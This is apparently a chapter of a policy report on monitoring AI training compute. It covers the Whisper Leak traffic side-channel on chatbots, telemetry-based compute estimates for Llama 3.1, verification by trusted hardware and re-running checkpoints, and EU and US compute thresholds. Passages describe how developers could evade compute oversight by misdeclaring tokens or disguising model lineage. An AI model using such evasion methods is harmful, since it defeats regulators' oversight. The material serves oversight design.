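In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft studied what an observer can learn from encrypted chatbot traffic, using 28 commercial language models. Chatbots usually send an answer as they write it, one or a few tokens at a time. Standard web encryption hides the content of each piece but adds only a small constant to its length. Someone watching the connection therefore sees a sequence of sizes and delays that depends on the answer.

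McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one to every model 100 times. They mixed these with about 11,700 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic. They tested the classifiers on versions of the question they had not used in training.

The classifiers were scored by AUPRC, which combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) and recall (the share of on-topic conversations that are flagged) across all alarm thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 100%. According to the paper's text, scores exceeded 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but its table shows 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes were usually more revealing than timing.

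The paper also projects 100% precision for 17 models when only about one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic and the classifier finds 5–20% of those conversations. The figure is 100% because the classifier raised no false alarms at those settings in the test. The paper's other projections are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated conversations. With a set that size, a single false alarm would have cut the projected precision at 20% recall from 100% to about 4.5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The experiment shows that topics leak, but its projections do not establish that mass surveillance would make almost no mistakes.

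They tested three defences:

- Adding text of random length to each message reduced the score for Microsoft's GPT-4o-mini service from 97.5% to 92.9%.
- Sending tokens in batches of five reduced the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini service from 98.2% to 94.8%. Batching worked much better on most of the other models tested.
- Inserting fake packets reduced the score for OpenAI's service from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

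OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose to add random-length text, a fix that McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. Some other providers declined to act or did not reply. All the main results predate the fixes.

Network measurements can reveal more than topics. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier studies in which researchers reconstructed plausible answers from the lengths of individual tokens, or inferred the language of a translation from the total response time.

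A cloud provider hosting someone else's chatbot is well placed to make the same observations, but it does not need them to look for large training runs. Hourly totals for each customer would show how much data entered and left the cluster, but would combine traffic from many conversations. McDonald and Bar Or did not test such totals, but their results with batching suggest that coarser records reveal less.

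Flow records inside the cluster raise a different privacy problem. *LLMPrism* uses them to recover the number of machines in a job and how the customer split the model, which Jiang and colleagues say customers conceal for privacy. A rule that allowed providers to collect any "network metadata" would cover these records, as well as hourly totals and the size of every packet in a private conversation.

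## Infrastructure telemetry compared with application-level telemetry

The software running a workload already records much of what a provider tries to infer from chips, power and traffic. A training program has to keep track of its model and its position in the data, and developers log its progress so they can restart it after a failure. These records contain several facts that hardware measurements lack, but they belong to the customer, who may want to keep them private or have a reason to falsify them.

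### What the software's records add

| Fact | Infrastructure telemetry | Application-level records |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity and lineage | Which chips worked together, and when | The model's name and version, and the checkpoint it started from |
| Parameters | A rough estimate from traffic or detailed counters | The exact number, and how many are active for each token |
| Training tokens | Energy or traffic that many different token counts could explain | The number processed in each step |
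| Purpose of generated text | Whether it left the cluster | Whether it went to users, a test or a training set |
| Failed and repeated work | Looks like any other work | Restarts, repeated steps and abandoned runs |

A model's lineage is the set of earlier models and checkpoints it came from. Lineage is probably the hardest fact in the table to recover from hardware. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta made its openly available model Llama 3.1 405B. Meta averaged several checkpoints from the end of pre-training, then trained the result further in six rounds. Each round used new data, and at each stage Meta averaged models from different experiments. A provider would have seen many jobs of different sizes, but its power and traffic readings would not have shown which weights each job started from.

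### Counting one training run both ways

A common rule estimates training compute from two application-level facts, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass needs about twice as many operations, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation. For mixture-of-experts models, it counts only the parameters that are active for each token. Trinity Large, for instance, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. With 17 trillion tokens, the rule gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A provider that estimated the model's size from its memory use would count all 400 billion parameters and get 4.1 × 10²⁵, about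 31 times too many.

Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, which makes it a simpler case. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, gives the amount of training data as 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This matches the training budget that Meta reports. (Meta's paper also mentions 16.55 trillion tokens, but that was a projection of the ideal amount for a slightly smaller model.)

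The hardware calculation multiplies chip time by peak speed and utilisation. Microsoft's web page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's figures for the whole model family, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. At the H100's dense 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, the chips could perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. Meta reports arithmetic utilisation of 38–43%, and at 40% the total is 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

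A provider that assumed peak speed would therefore put this model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the 2023 US executive order, although the training run used less than half that many operations. Assuming 40% utilisation gives an estimate only 16% higher than the one based on parameters and tokens. That assumption is less accurate for the two smaller models in the family, if they also trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

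| Model | H100 hours | 6 × N × D | Hours at 40% of peak | Utilisation at which the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.46 million | 7.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
| 70 billion | 7.0 million | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 26% |
| 405 billion | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 35% |

The utilisation in the last row is close to the 34% that Heim and colleagues assumed in their 60,000-GPU example. For the smallest model, a 40% default gives nearly three times as many operations as the rule. The hours may include work other than the main training run, and the rule undercounts small models more than large ones. Even so, three models trained by one company on one type of chip would have needed three different utilisation figures. A provider that billed all three models together would have had only the total, 39.3 million hours, or 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 40%.

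### Why the two totals differ

Part of the gap for the 405B model comes from time when the GPUs were not training. Over 54 days of pre-training, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or about one every 2.8 hours. Most were unexpected, and faulty GPUs were the most common cause. After a failure, training normally resumes from the last checkpoint and repeats the steps completed since then. Hardware counters record the repeated steps as ordinary work, whereas the 6 × N × D rule counts each token once.

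Meta says that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. Its utilisation was 41% during the main stage on 16,384 GPUs. Combining the two percentages gives:

1.10 × 10²⁶ × 0.41 × 0.90 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵

The rule also leaves out attention, the calculation in which a language model compares each token with the others in the same stretch of text. Attention takes more operations per token as the text gets longer. An NVIDIA benchmark page gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for training the 405B model on one 8,192-token sequence, while the rule gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶. Adding the missing 9% to the application-level total also brings it to 4.1 × 10²⁵.

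The close agreement is partly luck. The 90% is a minimum, the GPU hours may include work after pre-training, and Meta used much longer sequences for about 800 billion of the tokens. If Meta's utilisation figure leaves out attention, the correct comparison is 4.1 × 10²⁵ with 3.8 × 10²⁵. All the inputs also ultimately come from Meta, which trained the model on its own clusters. The calculation shows that Meta's figures are consistent with one another, but it doesn't test whether an outside provider could have reached the same total.

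An outsider who instead tried to reconstruct the parameters and tokens from infrastructure telemetry could miscount the tokens if the batch size changed during training. In this run, Meta increased it twice, from 4 million tokens per step to 8 million and then, after 2.87 trillion tokens, to 16 million. Someone who counted every step with a power or network meter would have got about 1.15 million steps. Multiplying that by the final batch size gives 18.5 trillion tokens, which is 18% too many.

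The size of the gradients could also mislead an observer. Scher and Thiergart's traffic estimate assumed that each gradient value took two bytes, but Meta's software combined gradients across groups of GPUs in a four-byte format. An observer who assumed two bytes would infer that the model had 810 billion parameters, twice the actual number, and would therefore estimate twice as much compute. The observer could avoid this error by seeing the one line in the training program's settings that specifies the gradient format.

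### Reinforcement learning and other text generated for training

Pre-training is the easiest case for both kinds of telemetry, because later training often involves a lot of text generation. In the 2025 and 2026 measurements described earlier, generation took between 49% and more than 95% of reinforcement learning (RL) time. These figures do not measure RL's share of a finished model's total compute.

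The share of operations depends heavily on how many answers the developer throws away. For Llama 3, for example, Meta used rejection sampling, in which it typically generated 10–30 answers per prompt, picked the best one with a reward model and trained on it. An average example in its fine-tuning data had 536 tokens of context and a final answer of 310 tokens.

Suppose the model writes 20 such answers. If processing one token in a forward pass counts as one unit, reading the context once and writing the answers takes 536 + 20 × 310 = 6,736 units. Training once on the chosen example takes three units per token, or 2,538. Text generation would account for 73% of the operations, even before adding the reward model's. Generation was a fifth of the operations in the RL step from *CTRL*, which assumed that the learner used every answer.

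With application records, the calculation is simple. If N is again the number of parameters, G the number of tokens generated and L the number used for learning, the step in *CTRL* takes approximately:

FLOP ≈ 2 × N × G + 8 × N × L

Generating 2 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model and training it on half of them would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of which would be for generation. Whether a developer has to report the generation operations depends on the rule, but a provider with only hardware measurements would have trouble identifying them.

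For example, if a customer's reinforcement learning (RL) run uses 7,000 GPUs to generate answers and another 3,000 to train on them, a classifier that examines each GPU separately could correctly label most of the cluster as inference. A provider that counted only the GPUs labelled as training would then omit most of the chip time used to produce the new model. Counting all 10,000 would include that time but overstate the total if some of the GPUs were also serving users. Neither Rahman and Tajdari's GPU-counter experiments nor the three power-meter studies included RL, so their detection rates do not apply to this case.

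Network measurements can help show whether a model is answering users or a trainer in the same cluster, because only the answers to users have to leave the cluster. A provider that saw thousands of GPUs generating text, with almost no traffic leaving the cluster, could reasonably ask the customer what the text was for. The customer might be training a model, testing one or running a large batch job whose results it had not yet downloaded. Request traces would help distinguish these cases, because they record which program asked for each answer.

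Even an accurate trace could become outdated. A company might save its chatbot's answers and decide months later to train another model on them. The trace would still list the purpose as "service to users", and only the later model's data records would show that the answers were used for training.

This mattered less for Llama 3.1 than it would for a model with a long RL stage. Meta decided against one RL method partly because the alternative needed less compute at that scale. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 took at most about 9,000 steps per round, while pre-training took more than a million. Steps in the two stages may differ in size, but the pre-training compute was probably close to the model's total.

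### Evidence from fault diagnosis

Engineers have compared the two kinds of data more directly when diagnosing slow or broken systems. They distinguish metrics (regular numerical readings, such as processor use), logs (messages written by the software), and traces (records of a request's path from one component to the next). Most metrics are infrastructure telemetry, while logs and traces are mostly application-level.

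*Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 diagnosis methods on a language-model service. Twenty used metrics, two used traces, and two combined metrics, logs and traces. The service ran a 7-billion-parameter model on rented machines with one A100 GPU each. The researchers caused each of four kinds of fault 30 times in the machines running the model. Each method ranked six components by how likely they were to be the source of the fault.

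The table shows how often some of the methods put the right component first.

| Method | Data used | Processor overload | Memory leak | Network delay | Throttled GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma | Metrics | 100% | 70% | 93% | 17% |
| CIRCA | Metrics | 40% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| BARO | Metrics | 13% | 77% | 33% | 20% |
| TraceRCA | Traces | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-source BARO | All three | 13% | 77% | 33% | 10% |
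| Random choice | None | 17% | 10% | 30% | 23% |

A method using only metrics did best at ranking the right component first for every kind of fault. On that measure, these results do not support the claim in the paper's summary that the multi-source methods were the most accurate. Adding logs and traces to BARO did not change its score on three kinds of fault and lowered it on the fourth. The other multi-source method, PDiagnose, often ranked the right component in its top three but almost never first.

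The test does not show how useful logs are on their own, because the only methods that used them, the multi-source ones, also received metrics and traces. Each log message came with its time and the service that wrote it. Traces did badly because the service handles many requests in one batch and does much of the work inside a single component, so a trace contains few steps to compare. Both trace methods regularly attributed faults to the gateway where requests entered the system, since delays showed up there.

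The GPU fault is the most relevant to compute monitoring. The researchers cut the GPU's power limit from 300 to 150 watts, which slowed the model's answers. No method ranked the affected machine first more than 37% of the time. GPU utilisation, the only GPU metric the paper lists among the methods' inputs, did not change. The researchers conclude that engineers need application-level measurements such as the time until the first token appears. Those would help, but a GPU power reading, which is infrastructure telemetry, would probably also have shown the new limit if the GPU had been drawing more than 150 watts before the cut.

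Another system did detect power limits without help from the application. *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) describes Unveil, which an earlier version of the paper called Reveal. Unveil runs on the provider's side of a virtual machine and looks for problems that slow a job without causing an error. It uses roughly 400 readings per computer, including GPU power and clock speed. When the researchers gradually lowered the GPU power limit, Unveil detected the slowdowns after 35 seconds on average.

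Unveil takes readings every tenth of a second and summarises them in three-second windows. It uses three statistical methods to compare each window with earlier ones from the same job, and raises an alarm only if at least two methods flag the window as unusual. It then identifies the three types of reading that changed most and searches a library of known faults for a similar combination. If it finds a match, it can apply a stored repair.

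In one test, Chen and colleagues placed a communication process in the wrong part of a computer's memory while fine-tuning a small language model. The job took 10.5% longer, but its software reported no error. Unveil identified the mistake, while a rival system that normally uses application metrics could not tell the faulty runs from healthy ones when it ran outside the virtual machine. The result supports their claim that a provider can find and fix many problems without seeing the customer's software. A provider may still lack some of the readings, because a virtual machine often takes direct control of its GPUs.

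### Why finding a fault is different from identifying the work

Unveil's success does not show that a provider could use the same data to tell what a model is for. Chen and colleagues designed Unveil to work the same way for training and inference, and across different kinds of model. A misplaced process slows both training and inference, so Unveil, unlike a workload classifier, does not need to tell them apart.

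Unveil's method of comparison would also fail in a compliance check. It judges a job against the job's own past, so a job that trains a model from beginning to end will look normal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Unveil can miss a misconfiguration that is present from the start and never changes. An engineer would occasionally miss a repair as a result, but a regulator would miss any forbidden training run that was already under way when monitoring began.

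Customers also usually want the provider to find faults, since faults cost them money. A customer hiding a training run would try to produce misleading readings, and nobody tested these systems against that. The systems' labels came from faults that the researchers had caused or operators had recorded, so the labels also contain no information about the purpose of the work.

Context can explain an unusual reading, which is the more useful lesson for governance. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) describes a system that detects anomalies in a computing cluster and then checks them against information about the jobs that were running. In one case, the workload explained a burst of power on a GPU machine, so there was no need to suspect a hardware fault. On 79 days of data containing 29 recorded failures and 140 deliberate faults, 91% of the system's alarms were correct and it found 82% of the faults. The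 system also compared similar machines and checked for physical consistency, so these results can't be attributed to job information alone.

A customer's declaration could play a similar role in compute monitoring. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers with very large clusters how they intend to use them, check the answers with a classifier, and investigate further when its result is uncertain. Checking declarations this way would be less work than identifying every job from hardware readings alone.

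### The costs of using application records

The most obvious drawback of application-level telemetry is that it can expose confidential information, and some records expose much more than others. To apply the 6 × N × D rule, a provider needs only a model's active parameter count and token total. Those two numbers may be trade secrets, but they reveal nothing about what any user wrote. A request trace could expose users' habits, and a full training log might show rivals how a developer designed its model. Scheinert and colleagues recommend that engineers record details such as model names and prompt lengths with each log message. Recording these details makes sense inside a company, but a regulator that only wants a total for one model should not need most of them.

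Application records can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues found a job whose software reported roughly twice the utilisation that its GPU counters indicated, even though nobody was trying to deceive them. Someone trying to deceive could report fewer tokens than the job processed.

Suppose Meta had declared 7.8 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B instead of 15.6 trillion. The rule would give 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies the GPUs averaged 17% utilisation over the hours reported. That is low, but NVIDIA's training jobs averaged only about 20% in Pedersen and colleagues' review, so a provider with only billing records could not show that the declaration was false. Tensor-core readings would make the discrepancy much clearer, because they would indicate about twice as much arithmetic as declared. The developer might say failures had forced it to repeat half the run, in which case the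 provider could ask for the restart records.

A false statement about lineage would be harder to catch. A developer could report the correct number of operations but describe the first half of a run as an abandoned experiment and the second half as a new, smaller model. The hours, energy and tokens would all be consistent with the report. Heim and colleagues compare this kind of evasion to "structuring" in finance, where people split a large payment into smaller ones so that the bank does not report it.

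The overhead of telemetry depends on how much detail it collects. Chen and colleagues report that a standard profiler for the PyTorch framework slows a program by 5% and produces 0.7 gigabytes of data an hour. A 5% slowdown would add about 1.5 million GPU hours to a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. Unveil slows workloads by less than 2% and produces 50–80 megabytes of data an hour for each computer.

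Compute accounting would not need a profiler, though, because training programs routinely report the time per step, and their settings include the sequence length and batch size. In NVIDIA's benchmark example, each step processes 252 sequences of 8,192 tokens in 12.8 seconds, or about 161,000 tokens a second. Adding up such figures takes almost no computation. Meta keeps a light record of communication between GPUs at all times and switches on tracing with higher overhead only to investigate a problem. A regulator could take the same approach.

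The software also changes quickly, which Scheinert and colleagues give as a reason to be cautious about adding measurements to it. A provider with many customers would probably need a common reporting format, because it could not maintain a separate parser for every version of every training program.

### Proving a record without revealing it

Confidential computing runs a customer's program inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor described earlier. A training program running there could add up the tokens it processed, multiply the sum by the model's number of active parameters and release only the signed result. It could also release a digital fingerprint of its starting and final checkpoints. If one run's final fingerprint matched another's starting fingerprint, the verifier could link the two runs without seeing any weights.

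Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that compute providers were already offering the necessary hardware, although these uses were still unproven in production. That same year, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon but doubted that the chips available then could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Monfared and colleagues had similar doubts in 2026, so the method may be more useful for ordinary commercial customers than for an agreement between rival states.

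A signed statement also covers only the machines that produced it. A developer could run part of its training in the sealed environment and do the rest elsewhere, so the provider would still need allocation records to check for missing GPU hours.

Signed logs are simpler, but they prove less. A signature from the customer shows who produced a log and whether anyone has changed it since, but it will still be valid if the customer entered a false token count before signing. It mainly stops the customer from later replacing the record with a more convenient one. A signature from the chip itself would be stronger evidence, but current GPUs lack the sealed log this would require.

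A separate device beside the chip might fill this gap. Scher and Thiergart describe one proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, in which a secure processor would save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. A tamper-resistant enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

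### Re-running samples of declared work

A verifier can also check a log by repeating some of the work it records. The developer saves regular checkpoints and declares the data and settings used between them. The verifier chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint, and compares the result with the later one.

Random sampling makes this much cheaper than repeating the whole run. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, its chance of finding at least one false segment is approximately:

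1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the segments are false, a verifier who checks 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If 1% are false, the verifier needs about 300 checks for the same chance.

The storage and compute needed for verification then depend on the length of each segment. The table applies 60 checks to a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. It assumes that each checkpoint stores 12 bytes per parameter and that the verifier has 1,024 H100s, each doing 400 teraFLOP/s.

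| Segments in the run | Computing to repeat | Time for the verifier | Storage for all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 64 days | 4.9 petabytes |
| 10,000 | 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.4 days | 49 petabytes |

Shorter segments require less computing but more storage. The larger storage figure is about a fifth of the 240-petabyte storage system that Meta built for Llama 3 training. The developer would have to keep every checkpoint until the verifier had made its choice.

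The two results may also differ when nobody has cheated. Meta attributed six of its unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong answer without reporting an error. It also found and fixed numerical problems by comparing different ways of splitting the model across GPUs. A verifier with fewer GPUs would probably have to split the model differently from the developer. It would then need to accept small differences without also accepting a false declaration. Repeating RL could be harder, because the model chooses its words partly at random and the trainer may receive answers in a different order each time.

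The greatest practical difficulty is choosing where to do the checking. The verifier's computers need the developer's code, data and weights, which the developer wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, and call this "a tall order". This might be easier for a domestic regulator, which could use an accredited laboratory with legal duties of secrecy. Someone would still have to build and secure the laboratory and equip it with enough chips to finish the checks in a reasonable time.

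Re-running declared work can also make external measurements more useful, because the verifier can measure how much energy that work takes. This information greatly narrowed Kimpson and colleagues' bound on undeclared work. However, re-running a declared segment cannot reveal a job that the operator left out of its log. To find such a job, the verifier has to compare the declared hours with an independent count of the chips and look for time that the log does not explain.

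It also cannot show why a developer started a particular run or what the developer later did with the result. People may be better sources than telemetry for these facts. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of claim, and note strong precedent for both. For example, an engineer who worked on a model would probably know whether a run described as an abandoned experiment was actually the first half of that model's training.

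## Monitoring legal compute thresholds

By December 2026, compute thresholds were in force in the European Union and California, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws make the model's developer responsible for counting the compute. A compute provider could check some of that count from its own records, but several kinds of computation that count toward the thresholds produce the same hardware readings as computation that does not.

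| Rule | Threshold for one model | Who has the duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Companies that place the model on the EU market | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Developers, mainly those with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
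| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers, and owners of very large clusters | Rescinded in January 2025 |

### The laws and their status

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act calls the company that places a model on the market its "provider". This is usually the developer, not the company that owns the chips.

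The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has so far relied mostly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It expects to use its formal powers where voluntary compliance fails.

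California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above this threshold is a "frontier developer". The National Law Review reports that the most demanding duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The definition does not specify how to estimate the total number of operations or how accurate the estimate must be.

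New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models and also required the owner of any cluster with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations a second to report its location and size. Reaching that peak takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format. A provider could use its own inventory to check whether a cluster met this threshold, without knowing what any customer was running. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

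### What the European total includes

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed rules for counting compute. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Developers should generally count all the computing that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes the computing used to generate training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. Computing used to generate data that are later discarded also counts. In the Llama 3 example, where the model wrote 20 answers and trained on one, the computing for all 20 would count. When a developer combines the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, the computing that produced those weights counts too.

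Developers need not count compute used for evaluations, or for research that contributed only through what people learned from it. They can also leave out compute used to train a reward model, or to train a larger "parent" model for distillation, in which a new model learns from the parent's outputs. The exclusion mentions training a reward model but not running one, so the reward model's operations during RL appear to count under the general rule.

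Developers can estimate compute from parameters and training tokens or from chip time and utilisation, the two methods that gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B. In the developer's best judgement, the true total must be within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 9 × 10²⁴ would meet this standard if the true total were between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ could therefore meet the standard and still be on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ threshold. A provider with only invoices could not check a total this closely, because it would have to guess the utilisation.

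The Commission's hardware formula uses average "GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind. The 50% in its worked examples suggests arithmetic utilisation, but a developer could easily use the busy-time figure from a standard monitoring tool instead and overstate its total compute.

Even an accurate count of the chip's operations can differ from the legal total. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, training takes about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The European Commission does not require developers to count the repeated work, but a tensor-core counter would include it. A provider might measure 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for a run whose legal total was 9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.

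All operations count equally, whatever their precision, so a provider would also have to know which number format the customer used.

### Early notification and modified models

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. The notification must state the total to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it.

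A compute provider learns about a large reservation at roughly the same time. It could ask the customer about the planned training before any computation begins, when there is no power or network traffic to measure.

A different threshold applies when one company modifies another's model. As a guide, the European Commission treats the second company as responsible for the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

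If the company cannot find out or estimate the original total, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A compute provider could estimate the size of the modification from its own records, but to apply the one-third rule it would also need to know which model the customer started from.

### What infrastructure telemetry can check

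The table compares the main items in the European count with the evidence available to a provider.

| Item | Does it count in the EU? | What infrastructure telemetry can show | What application records must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative compute for one model | Yes | An upper bound for the customer, and sometimes for each job | Which jobs contributed to the model, and its parameters and tokens |
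| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes | That a job resembled training, how long it ran and on how many chips | The checkpoint it started from |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, apart from training reward models | Which chips worked together, and when | Tokens generated and used for learning, and which model each chip was running |
| Generated training data | Yes, unless the data are public | That chips generated text that mostly stayed in the cluster | What the text was for, who used it later and whether anyone published it |
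| Abandoned runs | Usually not, if people only learned from them | Chip time and energy, as for any other run | Whether a later model used the weights or data |
| Changes to another company's model | The one-third rule applies | The approximate size of the modification | The original model and its training compute |

Infrastructure telemetry is most useful for ruling customers out. If all of a customer's chips running at their fastest rate could not have performed 10²⁵ operations, the customer cannot have used them to train a model above the European threshold from scratch. It could still have crossed the threshold by further training a model from elsewhere that was already close to it.

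This test clears fewer customers in Europe than in California because the European threshold is ten times lower. At 34% utilisation, about 3,800 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. But a cautious provider that assumed full speed in 8-bit arithmetic would have to look more closely at any customer with about 650 or more. Adding an external power meter might not clear many more customers, because even a perfect meter could miss a lot of undeclared work.

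The Commission excludes exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data from a model's compute total when their only value was the lessons people drew from them. But if a developer abandons a run and later uses its checkpoint to start another model, the compute from the abandoned run counts toward the new model's total. This reuse doesn't change the original run's power use or network traffic, so a provider that had correctly classified the run as abandoned would not know that its legal status had changed.

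California's definition describes the same work differently. It covers RL and later modifications but does not separately mention generated data, so a developer and a regulator might disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate text before the original training run. A provider reporting in both places could therefore need two figures for one model, and the developer would have to supply the details that distinguish them.

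### A customer over the threshold with no model over it

Suppose a European developer rents 4,000 H100s for six months. At 40% of their peak dense 16-bit throughput, the chips perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 2.5 times the European threshold. The developer's application records break down the total as follows.

| Work | Operations | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training model A | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | Model A |
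| Generating private training data for A | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Model A |
| RL on A | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Model A |
| Pre-training model B from scratch | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | Model B |
| Fine-tuning B | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | Model B |
| Exploratory research | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Neither |
| Evaluations | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Neither |
| Answering users | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | Neither |

Model A's total is 8.5 × 10²⁴ and model B's is 5.5 × 10²⁴, so neither crosses the threshold. A provider that attributed the customer's total to one model would wrongly report a violation. If A and B ran on separate groups of chips, network records could help the provider bound each job's compute. The provider would still need the customer's records to determine which model had used the generated data.

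Small changes in how the developer uses the models can change the answer. If it averages the weights of A and B to make a third model, their totals add up to 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Averaging weights takes very little computing, so six months of power readings would look almost the same. The total would also be 1.4 × 10²⁵ if the developer had started B from A's finished weights and done the same amount of further training.

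Compute used to serve users could also count toward a model's total. If the developer later trained A on saved chatbot answers that had taken 2 × 10²⁴ operations to generate, A's total would rise to 1.05 × 10²⁵ under a literal reading of the Commission's rule on private synthetic data, before adding the extra training.

The customer's figures could also be wrong by accident. With the permitted 30% error, an estimate of 8.5 × 10²⁴ for model A could mean a true total as high as 1.1 × 10²⁵. A sensible regulator would ask to see the estimation method and its assumptions before treating model A as safely below the threshold.

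### What the law asks of compute providers

No threshold law now in force requires compute providers to measure their customers' training compute or report it to a regulator. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to a cloud company only if it also places such a model on the market. California requires the developer to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, according to a State Assembly analysis of the bill.

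American policy on cloud companies and chip exports comes closer to placing duties on providers.

| Measure | What a compute provider has to do, or would have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Identify foreign customers and report certain large training runs | Not final when Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 |
| Guidance on AI training services | Seek a licence in some cases if it knows the work will support certain military-intelligence uses or weapons of mass destruction | Applies to US persons |
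| Data Center Validated End User programme | Keep inventories of exported chips and report twice a year | Applies to data centres in the programme |
| Remote Access Security Act | Follow any rules on remote access that BIS, the US export-control agency, makes | Before Congress as of July 2026 |
| Compute provisioning audits | Estimate and report each customer's total compute | Proposed by researchers |

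The January 2024 proposal would have been the most relevant to training thresholds. It followed Executive Order 14110, which Heim and colleagues describe as the start of a record-keeping role for cloud companies. They note that the planned duties covered only foreign customers and suggest extending them to domestic customers near the frontier. The proposal's customer-identification rules also rested on a January 2021 order, which the rescission of Executive Order 14110 left in place. But in describing the export rules as of July 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still treat checks on how cloud customers use computing as mainly a matter for the future.

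The guidance on AI training services is already relevant to some providers. It concerns work for organisations headquartered in countries under a US arms embargo, and depends on the purpose of the work, not the number of operations. Telemetry may show activity worth asking about, such as unusually heavy use by a biology laboratory, but it can't show that a customer intends to build a weapon.

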